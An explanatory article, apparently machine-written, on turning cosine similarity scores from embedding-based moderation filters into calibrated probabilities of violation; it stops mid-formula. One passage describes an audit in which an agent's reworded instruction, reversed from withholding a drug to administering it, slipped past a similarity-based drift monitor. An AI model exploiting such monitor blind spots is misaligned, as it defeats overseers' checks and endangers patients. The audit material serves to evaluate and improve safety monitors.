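# Can cosine similarity scores be turned into probabilities of policy violation?

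## What a cosine score measures and what a probability of violation is

Cosine similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A trained model called an encoder can turn a sentence, picture or video into such a list, called an embedding. Items with similar content tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions, so an online safety filter can compare each new item with a rule, a known violation or an approved instruction, and act when the cosine passes a fixed threshold such as 0.8. The method takes little compute, and an operator can change what the filter catches by editing a list of examples.

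A cosine score compares two vectors, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of violation. That chance depends on the population of cases and the people who label them. Anyone deciding what to block would prefer a probability, because it lets them weigh the harm of a missed violation against the harm of a wrongly blocked message, but converting a cosine score into one takes work and can fail.

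### The cosine of two embeddings

To compute the cosine of two embeddings a and b, multiply their matching entries, add up the products (this sum is the dot product, a · b), and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling a to (6, 8) doubles both the dot product and the length of a, so the cosine stays at 0.96. The vector (−4, 3) is at right angles to a, so their cosine is 0, and (−3, −4) points the opposite way from a, so their cosine is −1. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), a survey of vector models of language, explains that the cosine depends on the angle between the vectors and not on their lengths. Real embeddings have more entries, but the arithmetic is the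 same. The six encoders compared in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) produce 384 or 768 numbers per text.

The cosine formula does not refer to harm, rules or meaning, so what a score means depends on where training put the vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves that for some simple linear models, training does not determine unique cosines. Suppose a film recommender predicts a rating from the dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector. Doubling the first entry of every film's vector and halving the first entry of every user's vector leaves every prediction unchanged. But two films at (3, 4) and (−4, 3), whose cosine was 0, move to (6, 4) and (−8, 3), whose cosine is about −0.58. The proof does not cover the deep encoders inside most filters, but their scores are hard to interpret for a different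 reason. They fall in a narrow band whose position varies from encoder to encoder.

### Three uses in filters

Some filters measure closeness to the text of a rule. Kong sells software that sits between a company's applications and the language models they call. In Kong's tutorial *Use AI Semantic Prompt Guard plugin to govern your LLM traffic*, the operator lists forbidden subjects as short phrases, such as "Guidance on violating company IT policies". The software computes the cosine similarity between each user's prompt and these phrases and compares it with thresholds set in a configuration file. The tutorial also lists "IT policy and compliance guidance" as a permitted subject. Both phrases are about IT policy, so a prompt close to one will probably be fairly close to the other. The safety checker that ships with the image generator Stable Diffusion works the same way. According to *DiffGuard*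 (2024), it compares each finished image with 17 fixed embeddings of sensitive concepts and blacks out the image if any cosine exceeds that concept's threshold.

Other filters measure closeness to known violations. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at TikTok for harmful trends that appear faster than anyone can train a classifier. Moderators or an algorithm pick a few "seed" videos that typify the trend. In the evaluation, the score of any other video is its highest cosine similarity to any seed. The live system treats similarity as a measure of risk and triggers a review, a restriction or an escalation at preset thresholds.

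A third design measures distance from an approved instruction, so a high cosine counts as safe. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a "drift guard" in an agent system, where a language model carries out tasks and may reword its own instructions. The guard computes drift as 1 minus the cosine between the original and reworded texts, and raises an alarm when drift exceeds 0.4 (a cosine below 0.60). In one test, Frias changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it. The cosine was 0.9608, so drift was about 0.04 and the guard raised no alarm.

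None of these filters computes a probability, though their documentation can suggest otherwise. WSO2, another vendor, gives 80 as the example threshold for its prompt guardrail, which is easy to read as a percentage. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, natolambert, in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, described the Stable Diffusion checker as comparing the "class probability of harmful concepts", but it compares cosines. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* is more precise, explaining to operators that "matched" in the logs describes similarity, not the final verdict.

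Rescaling a cosine score to between 0 and 1 does not make it a probability of violation either. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes an image classifier, Q16, that takes the cosines between an image and a set of stored prompts and converts them "to probabilities" with a softmax. A softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the final values are positive and sum to 1. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with an "unsafe" prompt and 0.25 with a "safe" one. The softmax of these cosines gives 51% for unsafe. If the designer first multiplies both cosines by 100, it gives 99%. Neither calculation uses labelled images to check how often images with such scores violate the policy, so neither percentage can be read as the probability of a violation.

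### What a probability of violation needs

A probability of violation depends on the population of cases, the policy, and the procedure for deciding which cases violate it. Changing any of these can change the probability even if every cosine score stays the same.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines the prevalence of violations on Pinterest as the share of one day's views that went to content breaking the policy in effect on that day. A language model that can read images and text labels the content using instructions that policy experts have reviewed, and the team continually checks its labels against human judgement. Counting views instead of posts can change the result greatly. If one post in a thousand breaks the policy and that post draws 5% of the day's views, the violation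 rate is 0.1% by post and 5% by view.

The choice of population matters just as much for a single message, though it is harder to see. The relevant group could be all messages, all messages from new accounts, or all messages whose cosine to some forbidden example is near 0.8. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach, who observed in 1949 that one event belongs to many classes, which give different probabilities. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can measure the probability of an individual case, but anyone with data can measure the average over a large enough class and reject a model whose predictions for that class are wrong. So "This message has a 30% chance of being a violation" means that about 30% of the messages treated as being like this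 one are violations. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) makes a similar point about the debate over algorithmic fairness, where people often mistake a guarantee about groups for one about individuals.

An operator does not need to solve the philosophical problem. The sensible population is the traffic that the filter will screen, and the sensible class is the cases in that traffic with about the same score. The operator can't leave the population unstated, or estimate the rate on one population and quote it for another.

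Policies also change. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, had 50,000 posts from a contentious area, hostility between men and women, labelled under an original policy and a revised one. The revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total. The posts themselves did not change, so with a fixed encoder the cosine between any two of them would stay the same. A table that converted cosines into probabilities under the old policy would therefore not reflect the revision until someone labelled cases again and rebuilt it.

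At both Xiaohongshu and Meta, a "violation" is in practice an item that the company's review procedure has labelled as one. At Xiaohongshu, 20 expert moderators labelled items in five rounds. Lu and colleagues put a random tenth of each round through double-blind review and required relabelling unless agreement exceeded 95%. On its *Precision* page, which describes how it checks its own removals, Meta says that two people may review a sampled item, with a third deciding if they disagree, and acknowledges that labellers sometimes make mistakes.

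A different labeling procedure would give a different probability. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how moderation handles reclaimed slurs, cites a finding by Waseem that amateur annotators label more text as hate speech than experts do, even after both are trained. The two groups would therefore produce different violation rates for the same posts, and so different probabilities at the same cosine score. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) adds that majority voting can hide legitimate disagreement. If three of five reviewers call a post a violation, the majority label is "yes". A filter fitted to such labels estimates the chance that the majority would say yes, not the share of reviewers who would.

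Sometimes the text doesn't contain the facts that determine its label. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that whether an agent's action is harmful depends on what the user authorized and on whether the instruction came from the user or from another source, such as a document planted by an attacker. A command to delete a database, for example, may be routine maintenance or a disaster. The paper concludes that no function of the output can decide whether the action is harmful. That is right, but the probability of a violation is still well defined. For the delete command, it is the share of such commands, across the situations in which they occur, that go beyond what the user allowed, though this number may not be very informative.

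### Discrimination and calibration

Scores can be judged on two largely unrelated qualities, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well they rank violations above other cases. Calibration is how accurate they are as probabilities, so that among cases given a probability p, a share p turn out to be violations. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) expresses both in terms of averages. Let X be the forecast and Y the outcome, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Calibration is good when X is close to E[Y|X], the average outcome among cases with that forecast, and discrimination is good when the forecasts are far from E[Y], the average outcome across all cases.

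The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores above a randomly chosen non-violation, with ties counting half. Suppose two violations score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless items score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The violation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed directly on cosines, as Liang and colleagues did. Their best system reached 0.996 on 25 trends, which shows excellent ranking but is not evidence that 70% of the videos with a cosine of 0.7 were violations.

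To check calibration, analysts draw a reliability diagram. They sort cases into bins by predicted probability and plot, for each bin, the share of actual violations against the average prediction. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the picture into one number:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed rate − average prediction|

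Suppose 1,000 cases fall into two bins. The lower bin has 900 cases with an average prediction of 5%, and 18 of them (2%) are violations. The upper bin has 100 cases with an average prediction of 60%, and 45 of them (45%) are violations. The gaps between average prediction and violation rate are 0.03 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.042.

Moderators should be wary of the ECE. It weights each bin by the number of items in it, and nearly all traffic is harmless, so it mostly reflects the crowded bins at the bottom of the scale and hardly reflects the few cases near the threshold, where the decisions are made. The evaluator also chooses the bins, and *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) warns that reliability diagrams are sensitive to that choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports Ferrer and Ramos's objection that the ECE is not a proper scoring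 rule.

A proper scoring rule is one that rewards honesty. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits Winkler and Murphy with a definition in 1968: forecasters get their best expected score if and only if they report the probabilities they really believe. The Brier score, one of the examples Winkler and Murphy gave, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 or 0; in this form, lower is better. It is easy to see that it is proper. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty for reporting p is

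q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and only p = q makes the first term vanish. Over many cases the Brier score splits into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term that depends only on how common violations are.

Two hypothetical filters show that a filter can be well calibrated without ranking cases well, and vice versa. Both screen traffic in which 0.1% of cases are violations. The first gives every case a probability of 0.1%, which matches the overall rate but doesn't distinguish violations from harmless cases. The second gives every harmless case 0.80 and every violation 0.85, so it ranks them perfectly, but its scores are wrong as probabilities.

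| Filter | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score after the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Perfect ranking, 0.80 to 0.85 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 |

The constant filter is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives an operator no reason to block one message over another. The other filter's scores are absurd as probabilities, since they make harmless messages 80% likely to be violations, yet a cutoff at 0.83 would catch every violation and nothing else. The unadjusted Brier score is still much better for the constant filter. The last column matters most, because anyone with some labelled cases can replace 0.80 with 0 and 0.85 with 1 to get a flawless filter, while relabelling a constant score can't separate violations from harmless messages.

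### Three questions in place of one

Whether cosine scores can become probabilities of violation is really three questions, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones.

It is possible to fit a curve that converts cosines into calibrated probabilities on a given set of labelled cases, but this is a weak requirement, since even the constant filter meets it.

The curve may not hold for cases outside the data it was fitted on. A change in the encoder, language, policy, subject matter or rate of violations can change the correct probability for the same cosine score.

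Even accurate probabilities may not differ enough from case to case to act on. In the audit of Frias's drift guard, the reversed drug instruction scored 0.9608, and faithful rewordings scored from 0.869 to 0.993. Where reversals and faithful rewordings share a score, a calibration curve gives them the same probability, so the operator still doesn't know which to stop.

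## Why cosine scores crowd into a narrow band

*Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, which karmiq prepared for a talk, compares the word "cat" with three other words using two encoders. A multilingual version of E5, a family of text encoders built for search, scored "mouse" at 0.897, "house" at 0.883 and "clock" at 0.872. MiniLM, a smaller encoder, scored them at 0.313, 0.264 and 0.039. Both encoders ranked the words in the same order, but a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would match all three words under E5 and none under MiniLM.

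Part of the difference comes from the geometry of the embeddings and part from a setting used in training.

### How a shared direction raises every score

Scale every embedding to length 1, which changes no cosine, and pick two unrelated texts at random. Call their vectors u and v, and call the average of all the vectors m. Because u and v are independent, the average of their dot product is the dot product of their averages:

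E[cos(u, v)] = E[u · v] = E[u] · E[v] = m · m = ‖m‖²

So the average cosine between unrelated items is the squared length of the mean vector m. If the vectors are spread evenly over all directions, m is zero and unrelated items average 0. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.036 for 768 dimensions, so roughly 95% of unrelated pairs fall between −0.07 and 0.07. In such a space, a cosine of 0.8 would be very strong evidence that two texts have something in common.

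Now suppose that every embedding contains the same component, with a squared length of 0.7, plus an individual component at right angles to it with a squared length of 0.3. If c is the cosine between the individual components of two texts, then

cos(u, v) = 0.7 + 0.3c

Unrelated texts (c = 0) score 0.7, half-similar texts (c = 0.5) score 0.85, and identical texts score 1, so the range from unrelated to identical spans only 0.3. Researchers call this uneven spread of embeddings across directions anisotropy.

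An operator can measure this baseline without comparing any pairs. An identity in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) implies that for n embeddings of length 1, the average cosine over all distinct pairs is

(‖sum of the embeddings‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

For a million texts, adding up the vectors once replaces about 500 billion pairwise comparisons. The formula also explains why encoders hardly ever give negative scores, which is a common complaint. The average score over all pairs can't fall below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.001 for a thousand texts, so most unrelated pairs can't score well below zero.

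### Measures of anisotropy

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made anisotropy a standard topic in language processing with a study of three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Every layer of these models assigns a word a new vector each time it appears. Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 word occurrences per layer and averaged the cosines between their vectors. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Anisotropy is usually pictured as the vectors occupying a narrow cone.

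Ethayarajh also showed that a raw score can be misleading in such a space. If random pairs of words average 0.99, a score of 0.95 between two uses of the same word means those uses are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh proposed subtracting the random-pair average from each score.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could compute each coordinate's contribution across 500,000 random pairs of word tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of the language model XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine. In the final layer, the leading coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

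A large but nearly constant coordinate does limited harm because it raises all scores and leaves their order mostly intact, but one that varies a lot can determine the order by itself. To test for the second problem, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the leading coordinate and measured how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones in BERT's eleventh layer, compared with 99.8% for Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The dominant coordinates tracked a token's position and punctuation, and had comparatively little influence on the models' predictions. A filter built on those layers would therefore compare texts largely by features like position and punctuation.

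Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argued that the average cosine does not measure anisotropy. They define embeddings as isotropic when their variance is equal in all directions, which depends on how they scatter around the mean, not on where the mean is. Subtracting the mean from every vector lowers the average cosine to about 0 but leaves the scatter just as uneven. Their measure, IsoScore, uses only the scatter and runs from 0 (all variance in one direction) to 1 (equal variance in all directions). Every language model they tested scored below 0.18.

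The definition is correct, and the distinction is useful for filters because the mean largely determines where the band of scores lies, while the scatter affects whether the order within it can be trusted.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) provides the best evidence that these two do not always go together. Parupudi ran 19 encoders on seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels for similarity, paraphrase or logical entailment, and compared cosine with 18 other formulas that need no fitting. Parupudi called an encoder "crowded" if one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. Nine encoders were crowded, and the other ten were well spread.

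| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in the largest coordinate | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | crowded |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% | crowded |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% | crowded |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% | well spread |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% | well spread |

Parupudi judged each formula by its Spearman correlation with the labels, a measure of how well two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement). On the well-spread encoders, the best alternative scored higher than cosine by an average of 0.001, a negligible difference. On the crowded ones, the gap was 0.055, and the best formulas were those that limit the influence of any one large coordinate. Deleting the ten directions with the most variance raised cosine's average correlation on the crowded encoders from 0.324 to 0.417 and removed 87% of the alternatives' advantage, while deleting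 ten random directions removed only 10%.

The height of an encoder's score band does not by itself show how good the encoder is. Unrelated pairs average almost 0.7 on E5-large, yet cosine ranks pairs on that model as well as any rival formula does. Unrelated pairs score much lower on E5-Mistral-7B, but its geometry is worse.

Cosine can perform as well as any rival and still perform poorly. On the well-spread encoders, its correlation was 0.857 on a standard similarity test but 0.236 on PAWS, a paraphrase test built by scrambling words. The texts were also short and mostly English, and none of the labels concerned policy violations.

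### Contrastive training and its temperature

GPT-2 was never meant to produce comparable embeddings. E5 was, so its high baseline needs a further explanation, and its developers give one.

Encoders like E5 learn by contrastive training on pairs of matching texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For each question, the training program computes the cosine s with the matching passage and with other passages in the same batch. It divides each cosine by a small number τ, called the temperature, and applies a softmax to get a probability for each passage. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the matching passage's probability.

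The temperature decides how large a difference in cosine is needed to separate a true partner from the other candidates. If 999 others all score 0.1 below the true partner, the softmax gives the partner 96% at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.05 it gives the partner 0.7%, and reaching 96% would take a gap of 0.5. At the lower temperature, an encoder can therefore reach a low training loss with true partners at 0.85 and everything else at 0.75. Widening the gap to 0.2 would only cut the loss from about 0.04 to 0.000002, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to spread the scores out.

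The softmax also doesn't determine how high the scores are overall. Adding 0.6 to every cosine for a given question multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. Training usually starts from a language model whose vectors already share a direction, so the loss can become very small while much of that direction remains. This is probably why the band is so high, though the developers mention only the temperature.

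The *E5-large* page on Hugging Face describes scores between about 0.7 and 1.0 as "a known and expected behavior" of training at a temperature of 0.01, and advises users to look at the order of scores and ignore their absolute values. The E5 developer explained in a reply to karmiq that encoders like MiniLM usually default to 0.05, but the lower temperature had given better rankings in preliminary experiments.

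The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which makes the BGE encoders, reports on its *bge-base-en* (2023) page that the original release's scores fall roughly between 0.6 and 1, again because of a temperature of 0.01. It warns that a score above 0.5 does not mean that two sentences are similar, and advises users who need a threshold to choose one based on the scores on their own data, "such as 0.8, 0.85, or even 0.9". Version 1.5 has a different distribution of scores, which BAAI calls more reasonable. Parupudi's average of 0.316 for BGE-base is far below the original range, which suggests that those tests used the newer version. If an operator upgraded to version 1.5 but kept the old threshold, the filter would flag different texts.

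Users have repeatedly reported high cosine scores for unrelated text. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a discussion on Hugging Face, someone reports that E5 gives "armadillo" and "read" a cosine of 0.79, and the non-word "ajkshdk" and "here" 0.82. In *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, about an encoder called GTE, a query about a person telling their name scores 0.84 with "My name is Edward." and 0.79 with a string of random letters. One reply explains that the scores are good for ranking documents but are a weak guide to whether any one document is relevant. Another participant then reasonably asks whether people can't "just do probability calibration".

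### What an ideally trained score represents

Contrastive training uses probabilities, and we can work out what the cosine would mean if training succeeded perfectly. That meaning is close to what an operator wants, but it concerns an event other than a policy violation.

Take a query q and K candidate documents. One is q's true partner, drawn from p(d|q), the distribution of documents that accompany q in the training data. The others are random draws from p(d), the distribution of documents overall. If candidate i is the partner, the probability of seeing this particular set is p(dᵢ|q) multiplied by p(dⱼ) for each of the other candidates. Divide by the product of p(d) over all the candidates, which is the same whichever one is the partner, and what remains is the ratio

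rᵢ = p(dᵢ|q) / p(dᵢ)

This ratio is how many times more common document i is as a partner of q than it is in general. Each candidate was equally likely to be the partner at the outset, so Bayes' rule gives

P(candidate i is the partner) = rᵢ / (r₁ + … + r_K)

The softmax used in training has the same form, with e^(s/τ) in place of r. Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer is a proper scoring rule, so the loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. They agree whenever e^(s/τ) is proportional to r, and the factor of proportionality can be different for each query because it cancels within the softmax. Taking logarithms:

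s(q, d) / τ = log [p(d|q) / p(d)] + c(q)

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced this loss under the name InfoNCE and described the learned quantity as proportional to the ratio. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) stated explicitly in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that c can be any function of the item held fixed. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) reached the same result by the Bayesian route above and concluded that the ratio cannot be determined from the trained score.

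Adding the logarithm of r to the prior log-odds that q and d are a pair gives the log-odds after seeing them. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) So a contrastively trained cosine, divided by the temperature, estimates the evidence that q and d are a pair on a log-odds scale, apart from the offset c(q).

But the offset c varies between queries, and so does the score at which log r is zero. Suppose τ is 0.05, and c is 10 for one query and 12 for another. A score of 0.70 divided by τ is 14. Subtracting c gives a log r of 4 for the first query, which means the document is about 55 times more common as a partner of that query than in general. For the second query, log r is 2 and the document is about 7 times more common. In a filter, each forbidden phrase can serve as the query, so a single threshold for the whole list may require much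 stronger evidence for some phrases than for others. This is a reason to fit a separate curve for each query.

How much the zero point moves between queries depends on the training loss. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) studies encoders such as CLIP, which embeds images and text in one space and trains in both directions, from image to text and from text to image. One direction allows the score an offset that depends only on the image, and the other allows one that depends only on the text. Both conditions can hold only if the offset is the same for every pair, so in theory two-way training stops the zero point from moving. Gupta and colleagues caution that cosine similarity is bounded and computed from vectors of limited dimension, so it only approximates the ideal score, and some variation between queries can remain.

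Another kind of loss, the binary objective, fixes the offset directly. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) distinguishes binary objectives, which classify each pair as real or false, from ranking objectives, which place the true partner above the others. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, uses a binary objective, and *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) likens its training to logistic regression. If a share π of training pairs are real, the ideal output is log r + log(π / (1 − π)), the complete log-odds that a pair is real. Of the raw scores in common use, this is the closest to a probability, and the logistic function converts it to one.

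The deeper problem is that the probability learned in training is the probability that two items were a pair in the training data, not that either violates a policy. No choice of loss fixes this. Training pairs are things like questions with their answers and pictures with their captions, and nobody labelled them for breaking a rule. Kong's forbidden phrase "Guidance on violating company IT policies" could easily accompany a page explaining what those policies prohibit. A high score between the two would be a correct estimate of pairing, but blocking the page would be a mistake.

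Even for pairing, the softmax probabilities hold only for the number of candidates used in training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* that, unless candidate sampling improves, the gap between probabilities computed within a batch and those computed over a whole collection grows with log(N/K), where N is the collection's size and K is the number of candidates in the batch. In the earlier example, a true partner had a probability of 96% against 999 others. With the same cosine, its probability would fall to about 0.2% against ten million documents that scored the same as those others.

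### How far the arbitrariness proof reaches

The proof by Steck and colleagues that cosines can be arbitrary does not apply to cosine similarity in general, because its scope depends on how the models are trained.

The penalty on large numbers used in training determines whether the vectors can be rescaled as in the earlier film example, changing the cosines but no prediction. If the penalty applies to the product of the user vectors and the item vectors, rescaling doesn't change the penalty either. In the extreme case where the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. If the penalty applies to each set of vectors separately, the vectors can't be rescaled this way and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique cosines are the best measure of similarity.

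"Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" used simulated data in which 20,000 users chose among 1,000 items in five clusters. Different permitted rescalings of the same trained model produced very different cosine similarities between the items.

They expected the problem to be similar or worse in deep models, and suggested training on the cosine itself as one remedy. Contrastive encoders usually do this. Stretching one coordinate of a finished E5 or CLIP embedding would change the cosines and therefore the loss, so training does not leave that scaling arbitrary. The vectors can still change length or rotate together, but *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out that neither changes a cosine. Gupta and colleagues also found that separately trained versions of CLIP largely agree on the angles between images and texts, which would be odd if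 those angles were accidents of training. However, their theorem allows ideal scores from two models to differ by a constant, so an operator could not rely on this agreement to reuse one model's threshold with another.

The warning does apply to embeddings taken from a language model not trained for comparison. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) built sentence embeddings in three ways from each of four such models and tested them on 216 language tasks. In one model, the three versions had high cosines with each other but performed very differently, while in another, two versions had a cosine near zero but performed about equally well. For encoders trained on cosine, the narrow band and the moving zero point are better reasons for caution than Steck's proof.

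### Centring and whitening

If a shared direction causes the crowding, centring can remove it by subtracting the mean vector from every embedding before computing cosines. In the example with a shared component of squared length 0.7, this turns 0.7 + 0.3c back into c, so unrelated texts score about 0 again. Whitening also rotates and rescales the centred vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which stops a few directions from dominating the score. Timkey and van Schijndel used a simpler version called standardization, which divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. This brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity.

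These repairs can do harm when an encoder doesn't need them. When Parupudi deleted the ten leading directions from the well-spread encoders, cosine's correlation with the labels fell by 0.014 on average, because those directions carried real information. In CLIP, images and texts occupy separate regions of the space, and Gupta and colleagues show that shifting one region onto the other substantially reduces classification accuracy. It is therefore worth testing the effect before centring images and captions separately for a checker like Stable Diffusion's.

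Neither repairing nor simply rescaling a score makes it a probability, though it may look more like one, with unrelated items near 0 and identical ones at 1. karmiq rescaled the E5 scores so that the lowest in the list became 0 and the highest became 1, which moved "mouse" from 0.897 to 0.198. Removing "clock" from the list would lower "mouse" to about 0.12, even though the encoder and the word would be the same. Centring and whitening also depend on the sample, because they use the mean and variances of whatever texts the operator collected.

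These methods can change how well scores separate violations from other cases. But because they use no labels, they can't estimate how often cases with a given score break a policy. The softmax in the Q16 image classifier can't estimate this either.

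## Fitting a curve from score to probability

Operators can estimate the probability mostly by counting labelled cases. If reviewers label 200 messages that score close to 0.80 against a forbidden phrase and find 30 violations, then about 15% of messages with that score break the policy. Counting separately at every score would take too many labels, so operators fit a calibration map, a function that converts any cosine into a probability, using labels from nearby scores to inform each estimate. The map is normally non-decreasing, so a higher cosine never gets a lower probability.

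The operator first draws cases from the traffic that the filter will screen, computes their scores and has reviewers label them. The operator then fits the curve to some of these cases and holds out the rest to compare predicted probabilities with actual violation rates. Checking a predicted 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 400 held-out cases with that prediction.

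### Collecting the labelled cases

The scores in the sample must be computed the same way the live filter computes them. Many filters use the highest cosine between a message and any item on a list. That maximum tends to rise as the list grows, even for harmless messages, so a curve fitted with 20 items on the list will be wrong for a list of 200. A known violation on the list scores 1 against itself, so it can't also be used as a calibration case.

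A simple random sample often contains too few violations to fit the curve. If violations make up 0.1% of traffic, 2,000 random cases will contain about two. The operator can label more cases at high scores than at low ones without biasing the estimates, because the share of violations at a given score doesn't depend on how many cases reviewers label there. Adding old violations from an archive raises that share, so the operator has to correct the curve for the true base rate.

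The cases used to fit the curve should also be new to the model that produces the scores. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, warn against fitting the curve on the model's own training data. If the model separated those cases perfectly, the curve would jump straight from 0 to 1. They divided the data into three parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other two. An operator can skip this step with an off-the-shelf encoder, but not with one fine-tuned on the same labels.

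Duplicates cause a similar problem. In *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, Brown and Russell (2026) note that their main tests keep pairs of photographs separate, which doesn't guarantee that the photographs or the people are new. In moderation, copies of one viral post can appear in both the fitting set and the test set, making the map from score to probability look more accurate than it is.

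### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two numbers, a slope a and an offset b. For a cosine s, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

With a slope a of 20 and an offset b of −16, cosines s of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give a·s + b values of −2, 0 and 2, and probabilities of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. Each extra 0.1 of cosine multiplies the odds of a violation by e², or about 7.4. The curve crosses 0.5 at a cosine of −b/a, which is 0.8 here.

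The fitting program looks for the a and b that give the actual labels the highest probability. This is the same as minimising the log-loss, the sum over all cases of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, prove that the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Their formulas also imply that, with labels of 1 and 0, the fitted probabilities add up to the number of violations in the sample. The average fitted probability therefore equals the sample's violation rate, which may differ from the rate in the traffic.

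Platt's method replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme targets. If the sample has N₊ violations and N₋ harmless cases, the target is (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for each violation and 1/(N₋ + 2) for each harmless case. With 8 violations and 998 harmless cases, the targets are 0.9 and 0.001. These targets keep the curve's slope finite even when every violation in a small sample happens to score higher than every harmless case. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper curve would always fit such a sample better, so the slope would grow without limit.

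Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) show in *Beta calibration* that the S-shaped logistic curve is exactly right if scores are normally distributed within each class, with the same variance in both. The slope is then the difference between the two means divided by the variance. Suppose violations average 0.85 and harmless cases 0.75, with a variance of 0.005 (a standard deviation of about 0.07). The slope is 0.1/0.005 = 20, and if the two classes are equally common, the curve crosses 0.5 halfway between the means, at 0.8. These numbers match the example above.

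*Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) shows that the exponent gains a term in s² if the variances differ. The true curve can then turn downwards, and no increasing map can follow it. For example, the means could stay the same while harmless cases have a standard deviation of 0.10 and violations have one of 0.05. With equal numbers of each, the probability of a violation peaks at about 0.80 near a cosine of 0.88 and then falls to 0.34 at a cosine of 1. A similar drop could occur in a filter whose harmless traffic includes many exact quotations of forbidden text.

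### Beta calibration

Kull and colleagues found that many classifiers produce heavily skewed scores, and that Platt scaling can then leave the probabilities worse than the raw scores were. Their alternative assumes that the scores in each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. A cosine first has to be rescaled to that range, with u = (s + 1)/2. The map is

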